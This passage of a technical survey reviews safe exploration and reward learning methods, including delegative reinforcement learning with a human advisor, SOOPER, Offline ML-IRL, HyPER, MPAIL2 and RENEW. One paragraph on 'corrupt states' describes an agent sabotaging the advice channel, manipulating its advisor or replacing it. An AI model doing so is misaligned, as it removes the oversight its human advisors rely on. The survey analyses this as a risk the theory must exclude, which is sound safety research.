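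### How rational must the advisor be?

With a horizon of a million, β must be well above 10,000. This requirement is milder than it looks, because β applies to losses as a fraction of a whole life. A β of 10,000 corresponds to an inverse temperature of 0.01 per unit of ordinary reward, far less than the β = 1 of the noisy expert in the second section.

Kosoy illustrates the requirement with three actions. The first leads into a trap, the second gives a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1. At the minimum level of rationality, the advisor barely prefers the third action to the second, picking it only about 1.01 times as often. But the advisor practically never picks the first, because the trap loses a million units of reward, which makes the probability of choosing it about exp(−10,000).

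An agent that always delegated to this advisor would earn only about half of what is possible. The learning agent watches which action the advisor takes most often and then takes it every time. The advisor's preference is so slight that the agent would need about 160,000 observations before the difference amounted to two standard errors, so the omitted constants matter. The preference of an advisor with an inverse temperature of 1 per unit of reward would be much easier to detect, and both losses together would be about 2 per cent of the maximum value.

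At the fork, one crossing has an expected loss of a tenth of the agent's future reward, or 60,000 if the road would earn about 600,000 over the rest of its life. Even the barely rational advisor would cross with a probability of only about exp(−600). The agent sees the advisor take the road each time, rules out the worlds where crossing is worthwhile, and settles on the road without ever crossing. It still doesn't know the reward at B or in the trap. The theorem guarantees good decisions only in this environment, and the ambiguity from the second section returns as soon as the dynamics change.

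### Corrupt states

An agent that relies on an advisor could also do damage by interfering with the advice. It might sabotage the channel that carries the advice, manipulate the advisor or replace the advisor with someone else. Kosoy calls the resulting situations corrupt states. The theorem allows for them if some policy can avoid them for a long time while keeping most of the achievable value, and if the advisor avoids them with extreme care. The advisor must behave as if the agent would do as badly as possible after any corruption. The agent then learns to avoid corrupt states in the same way as it learns to avoid traps.

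Kosoy considers this much too strict, because by the time the corruption happens the agent may have learned enough to detect it and continue without advice. One reader noticed that the definition of "avoidable" is also loose, since it counts being hit by a brick in the second round as avoidable if the hit does no lasting harm, even for a policy that is certain to be hit. The condition therefore matters only for failures with lasting costs.

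### Objections to the advisor

Another reader asked how the agent can be safe if its advisor chooses every action, including fatal ones, with some positive probability. A fixed chance of falling into a trap would make regret grow in proportion to t. Kosoy replied that both the agent's and the advisor's policies depend on t, and that the probability of a fatal mistake approaches zero as t grows, so the expected loss grows more slowly than t.

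That answers the mathematical objection, but the advisor must become more careful as more is at stake. If an advisor makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 decisions, 10,000 delegations end in disaster with a probability of about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the advisor could make only one such slip in a million decisions. This is far less demanding than exp(−10,000), but people may still not manage it.

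The advisor must also know the true environment, which Kosoy admits is unrealistic. But someone has to know which world is real if an action is fatal in one world and necessary in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand. Kosoy therefore extends the theorem to advisors who only have beliefs about the environment. If the agent's prior treats these beliefs as well calibrated, the agent does about as well as anyone with the same beliefs could. If the advisor is wrongly convinced that the bridge never fails, the agent learns to cross every time and falls after about ten crossings, even though it acted correctly according to the advisor's beliefs. The calibration assumption makes such errors rare on average but doesn't rule them out in any particular case.

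### A weaker advisor in exchange for a known reward

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) relaxed the requirements on the advisor, and the 2019 paper developed this version further. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε. If all actions are safe, even an advisor that chooses at random meets these conditions.

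The agent divides time into short intervals. At the start of each one, it samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, it delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold of order t^(−1/4), which is about 0.03 for t = 1,000,000. Without this step, it would have to delegate whenever any doubt remained about an action.

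Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: either the bridge never fails and the advisor would cross it a tenth of the time, or it fails once in ten crossings and the advisor would never cross it. Whenever the agent draws the first hypothesis, it wants to cross, but crossing is ruled out under the second, so it delegates to the advisor. Each time the advisor takes the road instead, the odds of the first hypothesis against the second are multiplied by 0.9. After 33 such delegations, the probability of the first hypothesis drops below the threshold and the agent permanently gives up on the bridge.

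The table compares the two settings. The figures for a horizon of a million rounds leave out constants.

| | Delegative inverse reinforcement learning | Delegative reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Hidden from the agent | Known to the agent |
| Advisor | Prefers better actions, with very little chance of a fatal one | Avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally |
| Environments | General | Finite MDPs |
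| Total regret | t^(2/3), or 10,000 | t^(3/4), or 32,000 |
| Delegations | t^(2/3), or 10,000 | t^(1/4), or 32 |

The first row matters most here because the 2019 theorem uses one reward function for all hypotheses. The agent therefore already knows how bad the trap is and has to learn only which actions lead there. This assumption lets the theorem work with a weaker advisor and a small number of delegations, but it removes the problem of learning the reward.

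The constants are also large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and harmless mistakes that lose about one unit of reward, the bound on worst-case regret is about 2.8 times the maximum value at a horizon of a million rounds, even if we set the remaining unknown constant to 1. The bound drops below a tenth of the maximum only at a horizon of about 600 billion rounds. These rates require a finite number of hypotheses, and the designer has to fix the horizon in advance.

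The result allows for traps. A commenter suspected that it covers only environments in which the agent can always get back to every state, because a step in a proof discards states the agent cannot reach from the start. But that step doesn't require the agent to be able to return from the states it can reach.

A more serious limitation, according to Kosoy, is that an advisor who already avoids every catastrophe is an unrealistic model of a person. An agent that learns what is safe from such an advisor also can't help people prevent catastrophes they couldn't prevent themselves. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, mentions a variant meant to let the agent help in such cases.

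### Starting from a safe policy

A designer may have a cautious policy that already works, for example from a simulator or old data, instead of a person on call. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback while the agent learns a better one. Its algorithm, SOOPER, represents danger as a cost at each step, separate from the reward, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a budget.

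In SOOPER, the agent learns a transition model and a measure of the model's uncertainty. Before it takes a planned action, it adds the cost so far in the episode to the worst plausible cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below the budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. To avoid searching through all plausible models for the worst one, SOOPER uses the average model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain.

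Suppose a fall costs 1, the budget is 0.15 and the agent knows only that p lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Crossing could then cost 0.2, so the agent uses its cautious policy. The theory requires that policy to have some randomness in its actions; if it always took the road, the agent would learn nothing more about the bridge. If the policy crosses one time in ten, its cost is at most 0.02, and the agent slowly collects data. After about 144 crossings, spread over some 1,400 episodes, two standard errors on p are down to 0.05. The worst plausible cost of crossing then equals the budget, and with a little more data the agent may cross freely. It will have fallen about 14 times while learning this.

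The agent plans in the learned model. An imagined episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would still collect. The agent therefore prefers plans that do better than the fallback without triggering it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore, which gradually enlarges the set of policies it can recognise as safe.

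Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget. Total regret over N episodes is at most of order

Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ, like G₁ in the bound for UBP2, measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics. If Γ grew as fast as N^(1/7), the bound would be proportional to N and guarantee nothing. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise and uncertainty estimates that reliably cover the truth.

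### When the reward and the cost are learned too

The main proofs assume that the reward and cost functions are known, but an appendix extends them to an agent that learns both along with the dynamics. The agent plans with the highest plausible value of each, which makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. The safety guarantee and the form of the regret bound stay the same.

The extension requires the true reward and cost to be as smooth as the dynamics, and to lie within the agent's error ranges at every state and action. An agent can build such ranges if it measures rewards and costs as it acts, but not if it infers them from an expert at the fork, because it can't tell the trap from B however many demonstrations it sees there. Labels on imagined falls, as in ReQueST, could supply the missing costs without a real fall, but the guarantee would then also depend on the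 accuracy of those labels.

In the experiments, SOOPER learned the reward and the cost from observed values. It started from policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics and stayed within its cost budget on all five simulated tasks. No other method that stayed within budget did clearly better. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward over five runs without breaking the constraint.

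An agent can stay within the budget and still fall into traps. A budget of 0.15 allows 15 falls in a hundred episodes, and each new episode begins with a reset. Without resets, the agent could not continue after its first fall. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to learn without resets and how to limit the probability of ever entering particular states.

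## Do learned world models help reward learning in practice?

IRL is resource-intensive because it has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. The learner works out what a good policy for that reward would do, compares it with the expert's behaviour, then adjusts the reward and plans again. Without a transition model, each round of planning takes more trial and error in the real environment.

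*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much search this can require. An agent moves through a branching tree, and the candidate reward is zero everywhere except at one end point. With two choices at each of 20 steps, there are about a million end points, and the agent may have to try most of them to find the reward. When the reward moves to a different end point, the agent has to start searching again. Methods that only improve the policy a little after each change may still have to search the whole tree at least once.

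With a world model, the learner can do this search on a computer, but the search is no shorter, and the learner also has to deal with the model's errors.

### Fitting a reward to recorded data

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, consider a learner that can't act in the environment at all. It has a few expert demonstrations and a much larger set of transitions recorded under other policies. Their algorithm, Offline ML-IRL, first fits several neural networks to the transitions. It uses their uncertainty to compute a penalty U(s,a), which is more negative where the model is less certain. The learner then solves two nested problems. It chooses the reward r that maximises

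E[Σ gᵗ·log π(a|s)]

over the expert's trajectories, where π is the policy that maximises

E[Σ gᵗ·(r(s,a) + U(s,a) + entropy of π at s)]

in the learned model. The inner problem is the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1 and an added penalty. To avoid solving it completely for every reward, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy a little and taking a small step on the reward. That step raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what the current policy does in the model.

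The expert acted in the real environment, but the learner plans in an imperfect copy. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with an objective that is easier to compute: the expert's average return under r + U minus the best achievable value in the model. Apart from the sign and the penalty, this is the min-max objective from the section on large problems. It differs from the true likelihood by at most a constant times the model's average error on the states and actions that the expert visits. If the expert visits K state-action pairs involving N states, a loss in likelihood below ε takes on the order of

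K·N/((1−g)²·ε²)

transitions, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, with enough of them at each of the K pairs. If the reward is linear, the guarantee holds wherever the algorithm's gradient reaches zero. For other rewards, the algorithm may stop at a point that is not the best.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the data need to cover only the part of the environment that the expert visits. Under the assumed model of the expert, that part includes every state that any policy can reach, because the expert takes every action with positive probability. A deterministic expert visits fewer states, but no bounded reward reproduces such an expert exactly, so the theorem then guarantees only a nearly best fit.

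The penalty can also distort the learned reward, because the method assumes that the expert's choices already include it. Suppose the learner has little data on the bridge and subtracts 0.2 for crossing. The noisy expert's choices imply that the bridge is worth 0.3 more than the road, and the method treats this as the difference after the penalty. If the learner knows that the road is worth 0.6, it infers a reward of 1.1 for crossing instead of 0.9. Once better data have removed the penalty, a planner using this reward would choose the bridge over a third route worth 1 and lose 0.1.

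Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots with five demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The "medium" transitions came from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from a policy's whole training history, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of medium and expert policies. The table shows the true return as a percentage of the expert's. ValueDICE imitates the expert by matching how often the expert visits each state and action.

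| Robot | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, medium-replay | Offline ML-IRL, medium-expert | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 70 | 87 | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| Half-cheetah | 63 | 76 | 92 | 37 | 9 |
| Walker | 74 | 74 | 78 | 43 | 59 |

On the half-cheetah, Offline ML-IRL did much better when the transitions covered more of what the expert does, as the theory predicts. On the hopper, with medium data, it did worse than simple copying. The comparison gives Offline ML-IRL an advantage, because the other two methods used only the 5,000 expert steps, while it also used further transitions, a million in the medium datasets alone. CLARE, an earlier model-based method that also used these transitions, did about as well on the hopper but stayed below 18 per cent on the other two robots.

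Another test used a reward learned from the medium-expert data to label the medium-replay data, then ran an ordinary offline planner on the labeled data. The results were similar to those from running the whole method on the medium-replay data. Both datasets had the same dynamics, so this doesn't test whether a learned reward transfers when the dynamics change, as they do when the bridge's crossing probability changes.

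Later work questions whether offline IRL needs a world model. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, argues that the model and the repeated policy updates make Offline ML-IRL costly and less stable. Park's method learns action values Q directly from the dataset and lowers them for actions that the data rarely contain. It then fits the reward to

Q(s,a) − g·log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)).

According to Park, this outperforms behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and DAC on similar benchmarks. None of the three uses a world model, so beating them doesn't show that a world model is unnecessary. The convergence proof also assumes that each reward update maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. Park points out that this likelihood doesn't change with the reward while Q is fixed, so the algorithm uses the formula above instead. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm as implemented.

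### Competing with the expert

Ren and colleagues reduce the amount of planning needed by giving the learner an easier task. During training, a candidate reward only has to rate the expert above the learner. The expert may not be optimal under that reward, so searching for the optimal policy can lead the learner far from anything the expert does. Ren and colleagues show that the learner only has to do as well as the expert on average under the candidate rewards.

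They describe training as a game over many rounds. In each round, one algorithm picks a reward under which the expert does better than the learner, and another algorithm updates the learner's policy. Let E be the expert's average lead over the learner under the rewards picked. Let F be the amount by which this average falls short of the lead under the best single reward chosen in hindsight. Then

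(expert's true value) − (learner's true value) ≤ E + F.

The learner's policy is a random mixture of its policies from all rounds. The proof relies on the true reward being one of the candidates. The expert's lead over the learner under the true reward is therefore at most the largest lead under any single candidate, which is E + F. Simple gradient steps on the reward make F approach zero, so the remaining task is to keep E small.

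Suppose that at the fork the expert always crosses and the learner takes the road. A reward of 1 at B and 0 elsewhere distinguishes them, and the learner starts to cross. No reward can then distinguish the two, so the learner has no regret relative to the expert under the true reward. But the last candidate reward may still assign the trap as high a value as B. The guarantee holds anyway because it concerns the policy and doesn't require the right reward. Planning with an inferred reward can outperform a noisy expert, but this guarantee doesn't ensure that the learner will.

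Ren and colleagues developed two algorithms that keep E small. HyPE has no world model and trains on a mixture of its own and the expert's data. HyPER fits a world model to the same kind of mixture and starts its imagined episodes from states in the demonstrations. A simulated robot can start from an arbitrary state, unlike most real ones, and starting along the expert's route means the learner doesn't have to find it first.

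For an episode of H steps, HyPER's bound on the loss relative to the expert is

(e + 2·√m)·H² + F,

where e is the average planning error and m is the average error of the world model, measured by KL divergence. If √m = 0.01, the model's contribution is 2 for H = 10. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so this is a tenth of the largest possible loss. For H = 100, it is 200, the entire range.

In this bound, the error m is averaged over the states and actions that the expert and the learner's successive policies visit. The two-error guarantee in the first section instead needs an accurate model at every state and action. If the planner exploits a transition that the model gets wrong, its next real episodes supply data that correct the model. The reward can also change in response to whatever the learner does differently from the expert. This works only if the learner is allowed to act in the real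 environment and can survive its mistakes. The proof also assumes that the learner can represent the true dynamics, the true reward and the expert's policy.

In four simulated locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations each, HyPE and HyPER reached high returns with less interaction than the other methods, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. HyPER, which uses a world model, took only 150,000 real steps, compared with a million for the others. The world model did not reduce computation, because HyPER updated its policy 20 times per real step and HyPE only once, for totals of three million and one million updates.

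A harder test used a four-legged robot in a large maze, where earlier methods that learn by interaction earned no reward. HyPE did worse than behavioural cloning unless it could be reset to expert states in the real environment. HyPER did better than behavioural cloning without such resets, and it matched HyPE with resets using about a tenth of the interaction. However, HyPER's model had already learned from 80,000 recorded samples. A dataset of 10,000 or 25,000 samples would have had hardly any data for some regions of the maze.

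### Learning on a real robot

MPAIL2 learns its reward and world model while it acts. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm 10 to 15 demonstrations per task. The robot received the camera images and joint readings from these demonstrations, but no rewards and not the expert's actions.

MPAIL2 compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns how actions change that list. The reward model gives high scores to changes seen in the demonstrations and low scores to changes in the robot's own past experience. To act, the planner simulates 512 sequences of seven actions, each covering less than a second at about ten actions per second. It scores them with the learned reward, plus a learned value for everything after the seventh step. It then samples new sequences around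 the best 64, repeats this five times and executes the first action. UBP2 plans similarly but learns its reward from preferences.

The table shows the percentage of successful trials on the real robot, averaged over three training runs. For the methods that learn by interaction, "best" refers to the most successful saved version.

| Method | Push a block | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
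| MPAIL2, best | 100 | 82 | 55 |
| MPAIL2, final | 62 | 68 | 35 |
| Without planner, best | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| Without planner or world model, best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 94 | 12 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning with given rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MPAIL2 learned the pick-and-place task in under 40 minutes. But choosing the best version requires success labels, which a robot without a known reward wouldn't have. The final version is clearly better than behavioural cloning only at pick and place, about as good on the mug task, and worse at pushing. The reinforcement learning baseline had the same small amount of interaction and no pre-trained vision, so its failure shows only that it learns slowly under these conditions.

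On the real robot, removing the planner greatly reduced the success rate, and removing the world model as well reduced it to zero. The simulation results are less clear. After 500 training iterations at pushing a block from images, the full method succeeded 73 per cent of the time, the version without a planner 35 per cent, and the version with neither a planner nor a world model 59 per cent. Results varied widely between runs, and the version with neither also learned its image representation differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model. A version that kept the planner and the world model but didn't reuse old experience to train the reward, value and policy never exceeded 4 per cent on this task, so a world model alone is not enough.

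Han and colleagues separated the planner's effect more cleanly by running the same trained system with and without it. After 200 iterations, the system succeeded 70 per cent of the time with the planner and 36 per cent with the policy alone. After 500, it succeeded 34 per cent of the time with the planner and 63 per cent with the policy alone. While the reward is still changing quickly, the policy lags behind it, but the planner can use the latest reward at once. Later the policy catches up, and the planner does worse because it averages over several plans. The policy learned from data that the planner collected, so its late success may still depend on the planner.

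The world model also helped the robot learn a new task faster. After learning to push a block one way, the robot needed 60 episodes to reach its best result at pushing it the other way, 90 per cent. A robot starting from scratch needed 140 episodes to reach 88 per cent. By the end of training, though, the robot that started from scratch was ahead, with 80 per cent against 64. Reusing only the image encoder and the dynamics helped about as much as reusing everything. The robot received new demonstrations for the new task, so the knowledge of the dynamics transferred, not the inferred reward.

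Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, found a similar advantage in simulation. Their method, SAILOR, first trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, then learns a world model and a reward model from the demonstrations and its own attempts. When it acts, it searches in the world model for corrections to the copied plan. On 12 manipulation tasks, this worked better than copying alone, and on some of them it did so even when the copying policy had five to ten times as many demonstrations. Unlike the copying policy, SAILOR could also practise in the environment, so the result combines the benefits of practice and planning.

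### Repairing the world model with preferences

If the robot can't collect more data, people may still recognise some of the model's mistakes. *RENEW* shows them imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. Asking about realism rather than success matters because someone judging success in a maze may prefer an agent that walks through a wall to reach the goal sooner.

The behavioural model is again Bradley–Terry, but it uses the log probability of a transition under the world model instead of a reward. RENEW trains several world models and asks mostly about starting states where they disagree. It then adjusts the models to make the answers more probable, and repeats.

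This works best when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose people compare a crossing that ends at B with one that ends in the trap. If the model's crossing probability is p, it predicts that they will choose B as more realistic with probability

1/(1 + exp(log(1−p) − log p)) = p.

The model learns that p is 0.9 only if people choose B 90 per cent of the time. But someone who knows that the bridge usually holds may choose B every time, which would push the learned p towards 1. The planner would then cross the bridge as if it were perfectly safe.

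The preference labels in the experiments came from a program with access to the true dynamics, not from human judges. A model trained from scratch needed about a million labels to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. In mazes with 100 squares, 1,600 labels raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions were spread evenly. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But on two continuous control tasks, spreading the questions evenly worked better when each question compared two transitions, probably because disagreement between the models was a less reliable sign of error there.

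No experiment measured the true return of a policy planned in the repaired model. Even if 97 per cent of the model's transitions are correct, a planner can exploit a single false gap in a wall.

### Does success show that the reward is right?

The four systems differ in what has been proved about them and in what their experiments measure.

| System | Theoretical guarantee | Measured in experiments | Unchecked assumption |
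|---|---|---|---|
| Offline ML-IRL | Nearly the best fit to the expert's actions | True return | The expert's choices fit the penalised model |
| HyPER | True value close to the expert's | True return and real steps used | The candidate rewards include the true one |
| MPAIL2 | None | Task success | The expert is optimal, and observations reveal what matters |
| RENEW | None for the final policy | Prediction error and uncertainty | Answers reflect the true transition probabilities |

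None of the guarantees is about recovering the expert's reward, and high returns or success rates don't show that a system has recovered it.

In a simulated pushing task, Han and colleagues trained one reward on observed changes and another on states and actions. Both led to the same success rate, but late in training the first reward still ranked the robot's episodes somewhat like the true return, with a rank correlation of 0.27, while the second ranked them no better than chance.

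On the real robot, the learned reward correlated strongly with how close the block ended up to its goal. Untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar size, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. But every trained version gave higher rewards when the block ended up closer to the goal, whereas untrained networks were as likely to give higher rewards when it ended up farther away.
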